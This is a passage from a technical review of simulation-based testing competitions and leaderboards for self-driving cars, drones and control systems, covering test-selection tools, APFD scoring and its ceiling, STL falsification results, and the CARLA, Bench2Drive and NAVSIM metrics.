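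Most entries turn the coordinates into a description of the road's shape and pass it to a neural network that estimates the chance of failure. ITS4SDC, the best tool in 2025, represents each segment between neighbouring points by its length and its change in direction from the segment before. Suppose a road passes through (0, 0), (10, 0), (20, 0) and (28, 6), in metres. All three segments are 10 metres long, and the changes in direction are 0, 0 and 37 degrees. Moving or rotating the whole road leaves these numbers the same, which is useful because the car's behaviour doesn't depend on where the road lies on the map.

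Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, feed the two sequences into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Their LSTM processes the road in both directions because the driver slows down for bends ahead. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 stands for a pass, and the tool selects the road if the number is 0.5 or lower.

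The sequence matters because the same bend can be safe or dangerous depending on what comes before it. Güllü and colleagues saw the car get round very sharp bends near the start, before it had picked up speed, and leave the road on gentler ones after a straight. Averages over a whole road lose this information. An earlier approach, SDC-Scissor, used such averages, along with counts, as inputs to six standard classifiers. On 10,000 roads that Güllü and colleagues generated with Frenetic, the six classifiers had an average accuracy of 61%, the same as predicting a pass every time would give. ITS4SDC had an accuracy of 87%.

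Its successor for 2026, ITEP4SDC, adds the curvature at each point. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) calculate this from the circle through three consecutive points in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*. In the example above, the circle through the last three points has a radius of 15.8 metres, so the curvature is 0.063 per metre. An LSTM scores each road, and the tool puts the most likely failures first.

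*EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition* (Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, 2026) describes a tool that uses the same three kinds of feature but calculates curvature more simply, as the change in direction divided by the segment length. It replaces the LSTM with three transformers, networks that can relate any part of a sequence directly to any other. Two take the raw features as input and one takes rescaled features. The tool then sorts the roads by the average of the three predictions.

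RoadFury, which had the highest mean score in 2026, also uses a transformer but describes each road with ten channels of features. RTE4SDC is another transformer, pretrained to rank tests. KSERESNET passes features modelled on the derivatives of motion to a convolutional network, which detects local patterns along the road.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, draw each road as a 224 by 224 pixel image and use VGG16, an image classifier they retrained, to recognise failing roads. The tool, DRVN, keeps every road with a predicted value above 0.6. It starts its selection with a random one of these and adds only roads whose curvature differs enough from those already chosen, which keeps the selection small and varied.

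### Choosing tests in 2025

For ICST 2025, Birchler and colleagues gave each tool 80% of a suite for initialisation and had it choose from the remaining 20%, about 180 tests on average. They repeated this for all 36 suites. The baseline chose each test with a probability of one half.

The last column of the table is an estimate. It is the average number of selected tests times the average share that failed, divided by 70, the expected number of failures in a fifth of an average suite. The estimate for the random baseline is 48%, close to the 50% it should find.

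| Tool | Tests selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure | Failures found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 0.80 | 65 s | 78% |
| DRVN | 14 | 0.74 | 73 s | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 0.54 | 116 s | 55% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 0.52 | 129 s | 35% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 0.47 | 124 s | 45% |
| Random | 88 | 0.38 | 156 s | 48% |

ITS4SDC was clearly the best tool. Four out of five tests it selected failed, compared with 38% of those selected at random, and it needed less than half as much simulation time per failure as random selection. Most of the time saved came from running fewer passing tests.

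The organisers' measures separate ITS4SDC from DRVN much less clearly than the estimate does. The organisers counted the selected tests and measured running time, simulation time per failure, the share of selected tests that failed and the diversity of the roads. None of these shows what share of all the failures a tool found, so DRVN could come second on both measures of cost-effectiveness while selecting 14 tests on average and missing about 85% of the failures. A tool that selected a single test, which then failed, would have scored a perfect 1.0 for the share of selected tests that failed.

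A small selection makes sense if the failures it misses are near-copies of the ones it contains, as Bartlett and colleagues intended. The diversity measure doesn't show whether they are, because it calculates the average curvature of the selected roads. A selection of identical winding roads would score higher than a mixture of winding and straight ones. All the tools scored between 0.030 and 0.040 on this measure, and the random baseline scored 0.039.

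*SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports that SBFT's first edition drew a single entry. *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (Aryan, 2025) describes that entry's performance as strong, but only 19% of the tests it selected failed, at 218 seconds of simulation per failure. Random selection did better on both measures at ICST. Unless the SBFT tests contained far fewer failures than the ICST tests, the tool was mostly selecting roads that the car could handle.

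### Ordering tests in 2026

A tool that has to return every test can't improve its score by leaving some out, so prioritisation avoids the weakness that DRVN exposed. The main score in 2026 was the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD):

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} TF_i}{n\,m} + \frac{1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ is the number that fail, and $TF_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failing test. The name refers to faults, but the competition counts each failing test as a separate fault, even if several have the same cause.

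If the second and fifth of five tests fail, their positions add up to 7, so the APFD is 1 − 7/10 + 1/10 = 0.4. If a tool moves the two failing tests to first and third place, the sum drops to 4 and the score rises to 0.7. The best order, with the failures first and second, scores 0.8, and the worst scores 0.2.

In *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026) stopped using the 36 suites unchanged, because this could have made the evaluation predictable. Instead, they built new suites of 10 to 200 tests drawn at random from all of SensoDat. The ICST edition followed the same procedure, and its report includes ITEP4SDC and the random baseline for comparison.

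| Tool | Mean APFD | Mean cost-aware APFD | Mean time to first failure | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 0.83 | 52 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 0.83 | 55 s | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 0.83 | 46 s | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 0.82 | 48 s | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 0.65 | 78 s | 100% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.52 | 146 s | 100% |

All the tools beat random order, and none took much more than a second to sort a suite. The time to the first failure is of limited use for comparing them, because 39% of the tests fail and even a random order reaches a failure by its second or third test on average. The four leading tools reached one in 46 to 55 seconds, about the length of one drive, so they had almost no room to improve on this measure.

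### A ceiling of 0.81

The APFD scores need a different scale in mind from the usual 0 to 1. The best possible order puts the failing tests in positions 1 to $m$, which add up to $m(m+1)/2$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{APFD}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{m+1}{2n} + \frac{1}{2n} = 1 - \frac{m}{2n}.$$

The highest possible score depends only on the share of tests that fail. In SensoDat, 39% of tests fail, so the best possible order scores 0.81 and the worst scores 0.19. RoadFury's score of 0.80 is therefore very close to the maximum.

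Chojnacki and Madeyski (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization*, a review covering 324 studies, identify this shifting range as a limitation of APFD and prefer a rectified version. One simple correction is to rescale the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result has a direct meaning: it is the share of all pairs of one failing and one passing test in which the failing test comes first. With $A$ for that share and $f = m/n$ for the share of tests that fail,

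$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{f}{2} - (1-f)(1-A).$$

In the five-test example with failures in first and third place, five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the formula again gives 0.7. By the same formula, RoadFury put about 99% of the competition's pairs in the right order, ITEP4SDC 97%, EagleSemble 96%, RTE4SDC 94% and KSERESNET 70%, compared with 50% for a random order.

The ceiling also makes it unsafe to compare APFD across datasets. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports an APFD of 0.9 for its method on the camera-based drivers DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. Under the competition's formula, a tool can reach 0.9 only if at most a fifth of the tests fail, so the higher figure doesn't show that this method is better than RoadFury. The study also reports 0.2 for random ordering. Random orders average 0.5 under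 the competition's formula regardless of how many tests fail, so the 0.2 must come from an unlucky order or a different formula.

### The cost-aware score

Two orders with the same APFD can take very different amounts of time to reveal their failures if some drives are longer than others. The organisers therefore added a cost-aware version, which both 2026 reports print as

$$\text{APFD}_C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} CF_i}{C_{\text{total}}\,m} + \frac{1}{2m},$$

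where $CF_i$ is the simulation time up to and including the $i$-th failing test and $C_{\text{total}}$ is the time for the whole suite.

If every test takes equally long, this score should equal APFD, but only the first two terms match; the last is $1/(2m)$ instead of $1/(2n)$. With five equally long tests and the two failures in front, the cost-aware score is 0.95 and APFD is 0.8. If only the first test fails, the cost-aware score is 1.3, an impossible value for a percentage. The two versions would agree if the last term were half the average duration of the failing tests, divided by $C_{\text{total}}$.

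The evaluation software seems to use the formula as printed. With the corrected term, random orders would average 0.50 for any mixture of durations, but the random baseline scored 0.52. The error in the printed formula adds between 0.01 and 0.02 when averaged over the competition's suite sizes, which is consistent with that score. This is too little to affect the large gap between the leading tools and random order, but it is as large as the differences among the top four tools.

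### Orders that never arrived

ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble returned a valid order for only about one suite in seven, and their averages cover only those suites. A team whose tool returns nothing would have to run the tests in whatever order it had. If each missing order counted as a random one, with an APFD of 0.50, both tools would average 0.54 and fall below KSERESNET. Aryan and colleagues say in the ICST report that the failures limit the tools' practical use, but they don't lower any tool's rank for them in the results table.

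The suites that the two tools did sort may not have been typical either. EagleSemble reached the last failure after 2,053 seconds on average, while RoadFury took 3,273 seconds despite a slightly better APFD. EagleSemble may have succeeded mainly on small suites, which would explain the shorter time. A single road that the program couldn't process would spoil a whole order, and large suites are more likely to contain one. The organisers have not identified the cause.

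The number of attempts is also inconsistent. The tests came in groups of 10, 20 and so on up to 200 suites, and each tool used one suite per group for initialisation. That leaves 9 + 19 + … + 199 = 2,080 suites to sort for each of the 20 suite sizes, so each tool should have sorted 41,600 suites. ITEP4SDC's 5,941 successes and 35,659 failures add up to this total, but the ICST report lists only 3,600 attempts for EagleSemble.

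A total of 3,600 would fit 400 groups of ten suites, with nine left in each after initialisation, but the report describes groups of up to 200. It also repeats the SBFT figures for ITEP4SDC and the random baseline to the last decimal, so the ICST entrants may not have sorted the same suites as those two. With so many suites, this hardly matters for the gap between 0.80 and 0.50, but it is a reason not to read much into the gap between 0.80 and 0.79.

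### Had the tools already seen the answers?

The organisers did not tell entrants which suites they had chosen, but the tests and their verdicts were public in SensoDat. A program that looked up each road there and put the known failures first would have scored the maximum of 0.81 without predicting anything. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but training a network on SensoDat before the competition can have a similar effect, because the network may partly memorise the verdicts.

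At least two of the 2026 tools had that opportunity. Aquilino and colleagues trained EagleSemble on 90% of SensoDat. The competition drew its suites from all of SensoDat, so EagleSemble had probably trained on about nine in ten of the roads it had to sort. Gullu and colleagues also trained ITEP4SDC on SensoDat and don't mention holding any of it back. The ICST report describes RTE4SDC as pretrained but doesn't name the training data for it or for RoadFury.

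EagleSemble's own trial has the same problem. Aquilino and colleagues report an APFD of 0.79 on 6,675 tests drawn at random from "the available dataset". If that dataset was SensoDat, they had kept only 3,258 tests (10%) out of training, so more than half of the tests in the trial must have been roads from the training data.

The new suites were drawn from the same public tests, so entrants could not predict which tests a suite would contain, but the result of every test was still available. How much this raised the scores is unknown, though putting 96% to 99% of pairs in the right order is suspiciously good for a prediction based on road shape alone. A fair test would use new roads, driven after the entrants had submitted their tools.

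In the 2025 competition, separating the initialisation data from the evaluation data ensured that tools were evaluated on unseen tests only if they had learned from no other data. DETOUR spent about a minute on initialisation, which Birchler and colleagues attribute to training. DRVN needed about half a second because it was already trained. Bartlett and colleagues had trained it on SensoDat and do not say that they excluded the evaluation tests.

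ITS4SDC is the exception. Güllü and colleagues report that they trained it on their own 10,000 Frenetic roads, so its 80% is the best evidence from any edition that a tool can predict failures on roads it has not seen. However, when they tested the network trained on those roads on a second set, from the same generator and with the same simulator settings, its accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, which is no better than predicting a pass every time. The published figures imply that only about half of the roads it marked as failures in the second set did fail. It is unclear why the tool did so much better on SensoDat, where more than a third of the roads come from AmbieGen, a generator it had not trained on.

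Any success also applies only to one car and one driver. Güllü and colleagues expect different vehicles to fail on different roads, and they recommend collecting new training data for each. The network seems less sensitive to the definition of failure. In a follow-up, *A Robust LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, Gullu, Shah and Pfahl found that it still performed well when the out-of-bounds measure changed. For a different driver, a team would first have to run thousands of simulations to train the tool. This would save simulations overall only if the team then reran its tests often and the predictions stayed accurate after the software changes that prompted the reruns. No edition has tested the second condition, because the test results in SensoDat are fixed.

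## Competitions for drones and for control systems with formal requirements

Tools in two other competitions search a simulator for new failures other than a car leaving its lane. In SBFT's drone track, which started in 2024, tools place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. In the falsification category of the ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), tools look for inputs that make a simulated machine violate a requirement written as a logical formula.

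### Obstacles for a drone

The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based obstacle-avoidance system for the open-source autopilot PX4. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes PX4 as the leading research platform for drones. The drone flies in Gazebo, a simulator that supplies a virtual vehicle and its sensor data. A program called Aerialist sets up each flight and collects the log. A single flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025).

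A tool receives a mission, which is a list of waypoints over empty ground, and may add up to four boxes. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024 - CPS-UAV Test Case Generation Track* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) requires the boxes to stand on the ground, rise above the drone's flight height, fit inside a set rectangle and not overlap. The boxes must also leave the drone a way through. The drone fails a test if it crashes or comes within 1.5 metres of a box.

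In 2024 a flight earned five points if the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to a box, two points below 1 metre, one point below 1.5 metres and otherwise none. The organisers flew each test five times and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{10\,\bar{p}}{k^2\,\bar{T}},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average number of points, $k$ the number of boxes and $\bar{T}$ the average flight time in minutes.

Squaring the number of boxes strongly favours simple layouts. Khatiri and colleagues consider layouts with only two boxes more realistic and easier to set up in the real world, which is a fair reason to prefer them, but the formula also ranks some near misses above collisions. If every flight lasts two minutes, a crash into a lone box scores 25, passing 1.4 metres from a lone box scores 5, and a crash in a four-box layout scores 1.6.

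### Unflown tests decided the 2024 ranking

Six tools and a baseline called Surrealist competed on six missions, with 200 simulations per mission. Some tools submitted more than 100 tests for a single mission, so the organisers ran 20 randomly chosen tests from each large suite. Each remaining test earned half the average score of those 20. A penalty then lowered the total if flight paths were almost identical.

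| Tool | Tests submitted | Official score | Score without unflown tests (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | 414 | 53.69 | 25.2 |
| TUMB | 707 | 52.00 | 14.0 |
| CAMBA | 234 | 41.11 | 27.1 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 83 | 21.31 | 19.9 |
| AmbieGen | 358 | 18.47 | 8.2 |
| Surrealist | 43 | 9.67 | 9.7 |
| TAIiST | 88 | 5.81 | 5.4 |

The last column excludes credit for unflown tests. When a tool submitted $n > 20$ tests for a mission, the flown tests accounted for $40/(n+20)$ of its score. Without the credit for unflown tests, CAMBA would have won narrowly and TUMB would have dropped from second place to fourth. On one mission TUMB submitted 151 tests, and the 131 that nobody flew again accounted for 77% of its score.

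WOGAN-UAV adapts WOGAN's road generator for drone tests. TUMB, whose team includes both people who wrote CRAG, searches a tree in which each level adds another box. CAMBA always places two boxes and adjusts them using the logs of earlier flights.

Many of the submitted failures did not recur, which makes the credit for unflown tests harder to defend. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the results for three of the missions from the published flight records. They call a test critical if the drone's closest distance, averaged over repeated flights, is below 1.5 metres. By that measure, 30 of WOGAN-UAV's 60 flown tests were critical, 25 of TUMB's 60 and 8 of CAMBA's 51. The tools were supposed to submit only failing tests, but flights through the same layout vary.

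### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Both ICST and SBFT hosted the drone track from 2025. The organisers halved the budget to 100 simulations per mission, let each tool choose the 20 tests to fly and gave no credit for any others. They also ranked failures and diversity separately, with weights of 75% and 25%. In 2025, diversity was higher when the boxes in different tests overlapped less on the map.

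*SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) reports results for two entries and a baseline on three missions. The entries were OptObstacles and a tool by Shrinah and Eder, which screens obstacle layouts with a path simulator that is about ten times faster than Gazebo, then runs flights only through the promising ones. ICST's *Tool Competition* (2025) lists Evolv-1, PALM and TGen-UQ. TGen-UQ learns by trial and error where to put boxes, balancing placements that have worked against ones it has hardly tried.

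For 2026 the organisers reduced the weight of failures to 50% and split the rest between the variety of the boxes and the variety of the flight paths. According to ICST's call for entries, each venue ranks its own participants. *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), the organisers' data record, lists four missions. The entries were Intelligent-UAV-Gen and TLQD.

Shrinah and colleagues also recalculated the results of these two editions, using the three missions that appeared in every edition. They pooled the results from the two venues and added a new tool of their own, so their ranking is not the official one. Among the competition entries, Shrinah and Eder's earlier tool came first for 2025, ahead of Evolv-1, and Intelligent-UAV-Gen came first for 2026, ahead of TLQD.

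Intelligent-UAV-Gen had 43 critical tests out of 56, and TLQD had 21 out of 60. TLQD's flight paths were far more varied on all three missions. However, the 2026 diversity measure also counts flights on which the drone kept a safe distance, so TLQD earned some of its diversity points from tests that found no unsafe behaviour. The road competitions avoided this by measuring diversity only among failures.

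Varied box layouts did not always produce varied flight paths. In the 2026 comparison, Shrinah and colleagues' new tool generated the most varied layouts on every mission, but it ranked third or fourth out of four for the variety of flight paths. They suspect that its small boxes, all near one stretch of the route, pushed the drone only slightly off course.

The new tool trains a small neural network to predict, from the position and shape of two boxes, how close the drone will come to them. It then flies only the layouts that the network predicts to be dangerous. Of its 900 flights across the benchmarks, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with 10% for the random generator that produced the training data. Producing that data took 2,716 simulations, which don't count towards the competition budget. If they are included, the tool needs about 830 flights at these rates to find as many critical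 flights as the random generator would with the same total number of simulations, so in this study the two were roughly equal. The tool would save time on further missions if the network's predictions remained good. The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on the kind of mission it had trained on and 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the competition's missions.

### Requirements as formulas

The ARCH competition replaces a fixed failure rule with *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 km/h for the first 20 seconds becomes

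$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v < 120),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment in this window". A second operator, $\mathbf{F}$, means "at some moment in this window".

Each run then has a *robustness* value, $\rho$, the signed margin by which it meets the requirement. Here the margin depends on the worst moment:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20}\,\bigl(120 - v(t)\bigr).$$

A run with a top speed of 113 km/h has a robustness of +7. If the car reaches 124 km/h, even for an instant, the value is −4 and the run violates the requirement. A car that reaches 130 km/h only after 25 seconds still passes. The search tool tries to push the value below zero, and a drop from +7 to +2 indicates progress even though both runs pass.

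The operator $\mathbf{F}$ takes the largest margin in its window, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the margin's sign.

When a requirement combines quantities on different scales, its robustness value can hide a near miss. One ARCH requirement, AT6a, states that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. A run meets it if the engine exceeds its limit or the speed stays below its own, so the robustness is the larger of the two margins. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the speed reaches 36 in the first four seconds. The margins are +400 and −1, so the robustness is +400 even though the speed is already too high. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, addresses this by measuring margins for selected parts of the formula and treating the others as true or false.

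### Two benchmarks

AT6a belongs to the automatic-transmission benchmark, a model of a car in the simulation software Simulink. The tool sets the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over time. The model's controller selects one of four gears, and the outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The benchmark's requirement AT1 has the same form as the speed example, with a limit of 120 in the model's own units.

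AT1 is hard to violate because the car can barely go fast enough. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) show that full throttle for 20 seconds gives a speed of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2. Easing off after about 17 seconds gives a speed of 119.6 and a robustness of about +0.4.

The chasing-cars benchmark models five cars in a line. The tool controls the throttle and brake of the first, and a fixed algorithm drives the other four. Requirement CC1 limits the gap between the last two cars to 40 for 100 seconds. The more complicated CC4 requires that, from any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 begins within 30 seconds. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, explain that these requirements are artificial and serve to study how a formula's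 complexity affects the search.

The 2021 edition was also the first in which the organisers independently reran the inputs that tools had reported as violations. They found configuration errors and discrepancies in the calculations.

### Simulations needed in 2026

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. Each had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The table covers the stricter of two input formats, in which every tool must hold its inputs constant for fixed intervals. The eighth tool, FalCAuN, doesn't support this format. Each entry gives the number of successful runs and the mean number of simulations those runs took to reach the first violation. AT54 requires the car to stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it.

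| Tool | AT1 | AT54 | CC1 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 10 (47.9) | 10 (16.4) | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (31.4) | 10 (8.5) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (119.0) | 10 (32.5) | 1 (557.0) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (5.1) | 8 (43.6) |
| FlexiFal | no result | 10 (102.5) | 10 (192.0) | no result |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (38.8) | 8 (522.8) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 10 (2.4) | no result |
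| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (18.0) | 1 (1,387.3) |

Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, partly because not every tool attempted every requirement. The means also leave out failed runs, which makes tools that sometimes fail look more efficient. If ForeSee's two failed runs on AT1 used their whole budget, it needed about 850 simulations per violation instead of 473. Ψ-TaLiRo is at a disadvantage because the algorithm in the table shares its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model.

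CRLFal, a newcomer, did well on all four requirements. It uses reinforcement learning and receives a reward during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation, whereas most tools get one robustness value at the end.

GLLMPro, also new, asks the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs and tells it the real names of the signals. Given a "throttle" and a limit on speed, it violated AT1 on the first simulation in every run. This takes little insight, because the violating input lies at the extreme of the input range, and Breach, a tool in the 2021 edition, routinely tried extreme values first. The benchmark has been public for years, so GPT-5 may also have seen it in training. On AT54, where the right pedal movements are less obvious, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random search.

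Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a similar pattern with their tool, which uses the smaller GPT-5 mini on the looser input format. It equalled or beat the best 2025 tools on 14 of 21 requirements, and it violated six of those 14 on the first simulation in every run. It never violated AT54 or the matching requirement for first gear, though it had only 100 simulations per run.

### Requirements that no tool violated

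In 2026, three requirements had at least one input format in which no tool found a violation. SC requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. NNx concerns a magnet that a neural network holds in the air, and the looser format was the only one in which no tool found a violation. SB2 belongs to a set of artificial models built for the competition.

Two of the three, SC and NNx, can be violated. In 2025 a tool called FReaK violated SC after an average of 45 simulations and NNx after an average of 192, but its team did not enter in 2026. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool also violated NNx on its first simulation in every run. No tool violated SB2 in 2025 either, but that doesn't prove that no input can violate it.

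Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to fill this gap by estimating what share of all possible inputs violate a requirement, with 95% confidence bounds. Its bounds don't look reliable. For AT52, the second-gear version of AT54, it gave an upper bound of zero in the stricter format, although it had found a violation in all ten runs. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate the requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them.

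### What carries over to driving

STL and its robustness value apply directly to the road competitions. The out-of-bounds rule requires that the share of the car outside the lane never exceed the tolerance, and its robustness is the tolerance minus the largest share. If the largest share is 26%, the robustness is +0.59 under BeamNG.AI's tolerance and −0.16 under DAVE-2's. STL can also express rules that are not used in the road competitions, such as returning to the lane within two seconds.

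Tool rankings transfer less well because each competition rewards something different. ARCH counts the simulations up to the first violation and nothing after it, which suits a developer who wants to know whether a requirement can fail at all. The drone track rewards finding many simple and varied failures within a fixed budget, which is more useful for finding separate faults. A tool that stopped after immediately finding one violation would excel at ARCH but score poorly in the drone track. Rankings can differ even when the tasks are similar. AmbieGen won the 2022 road competition but came fifth in the drone track.

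The automatic-transmission results are of little use for judging driving software, because the testing tool operates the pedals. The chasing cars benchmark is closer to driving software, because its four followers react to the car ahead much as adaptive cruise control does, but they have no sensors that could misjudge a distance.

PX4-Avoidance does have to detect obstacles with a camera, so the drone track has more in common with vision-based driving. Its failure counts still don't transfer to cars, because a car has to stay in a lane among moving traffic, while the drone flies in open space around stationary boxes. The finding that varied boxes led to similar flights is more relevant to driving tests. Tests on empty roads found a strong link between varied roads and varied driving, but the drone results are a reason to check that link again before relying on it in tests with obstacles.

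## Leaderboards that rank driving systems in simulated traffic

Leaderboards rank driving systems rather than the tools that test them. They include other road users, traffic lights and a route to follow, which the road competitions leave out. The CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive run in the CARLA simulator, while nuPlan and NAVSIM start from recordings of real traffic.

| Benchmark | One test | What the system receives | Does other traffic react? |
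|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | A route of 7 to 10 km with many incidents | Up to 8 cameras, 2 lidars and 4 radars, plus position, motion and speed; a detailed map in one track | Yes |
| Bench2Drive | A route of about 150 m with one incident | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars, position and motion | Yes |
| nuPlan | A recorded traffic scene | Positions of surrounding objects, no images | In one of two modes |
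| NAVSIM | A four-second plan in a recorded scene | 8 cameras, lidar, the car's recent motion | Not in version 1 |

### The CARLA driving score

A system on the CARLA Leaderboard gets a destination and a list of waypoints, which can be hundreds of metres apart. It has to merge, cross junctions and roundabouts, yield to emergency vehicles and cope with pedestrians and cyclists, sometimes in rain, fog or at night.

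CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for a route as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ a coefficient for their severity. The final score is the average over all routes. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the older rule, which multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction.

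| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor after one, in 2.1 | Factor for each, in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a car completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light, its penalty factor under version 2.1 is 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.476, and its driving score is 38.1. Version 2.0 would give a driving score of 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

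Both versions also penalise driving much more slowly than nearby traffic and taking more than four minutes to get past a blocked scenario. Distance driven off the road earns no credit. A route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 seconds.

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under both formulas, but repeated infractions lowered it far more under the old one. Teams noticed that under version 2.0 they could score higher by stopping the car partway through a route. CARLA Leaderboard gives this as the reason for the new formula, which took effect in March 2025. For example, a car that hit two vehicles in each half of a route scored 18.0 under the old formula if it stopped halfway and 13.0 if it finished. Under the new formula, it scores 20.8 if it stops halfway and 26.3 if it finishes.

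The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions come at a steady rate, because $x/(1 + kx)$ always grows with the distance $x$. The incentive remains when the infractions come late in the route. A car that gets halfway without an infraction has 50 points, but if it continues and hits two vehicles before the finish, its score drops to 41.7.

The formula also gives very different drives the same score. A car that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route scores 50, as does a car that drives faultlessly but stops halfway.

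### Bench2Drive and its short routes

In *Bench2Drive* (2024), Jia, Yang and colleagues argue that the CARLA Leaderboard's routes are too long to tell systems apart. In June 2024, every entry scored below 10 out of 100. They instead designed 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a parked car's door opening, roadworks blocking the lane, or another driver running a red light. Because each route tests one scenario, the benchmark can report separate success rates for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying signs.

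Bench2Drive keeps version 2.0's multiplied penalties but leaves the speed penalty out of the driving score (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). It reports speed separately as "efficiency", along with a *success rate*, the share of routes that a system finishes in time without any infraction. A system that finished all 220 routes but ran one red light on each would have a driving score of 70 and a success rate of zero.

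A fourth measure, comfort, mostly reflects how long a car stands still, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). Across eight systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Among other errors, the code compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so almost any movement counts as uncomfortable.

### Why NAVSIM scores a short plan

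nuPlan tests planning alone. The planner receives the surrounding road users as boxes on a map, and Jia and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for end-to-end systems, which need sensor data. The planner does drive in a closed loop, among vehicles that either replay their recorded motion or, in a second mode, adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. The score multiplies terms for serious errors, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, by a weighted average of terms for progress, safety margin, speed limit and comfort.

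NAVSIM uses about 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings and adds the camera images. The cameras recorded only the view from the human driver's path, so no real image exists of what a system would see after steering away from it. NAVSIM avoids this problem by having the system produce a single plan for the next four seconds. A simple controller then drives a simulated car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

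This is more informative than the usual offline score, which measures how far a plan lies from the human's path. In Jia and colleagues' tests, UniAD had a smaller average error than TCP-traj (0.73 metres against 1.70) but successfully completed only 10% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 27% for TCP-traj.

*NAVSIM* (2024) calls its measure the PDM score, after the rule-based planner whose scoring function it adapts. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula as

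$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12},$$

where $NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and $C$ for comfort. A plan that does everything right but makes only 80% of the reference progress scores 0.917. If it also leaves the drivable area, it scores zero.

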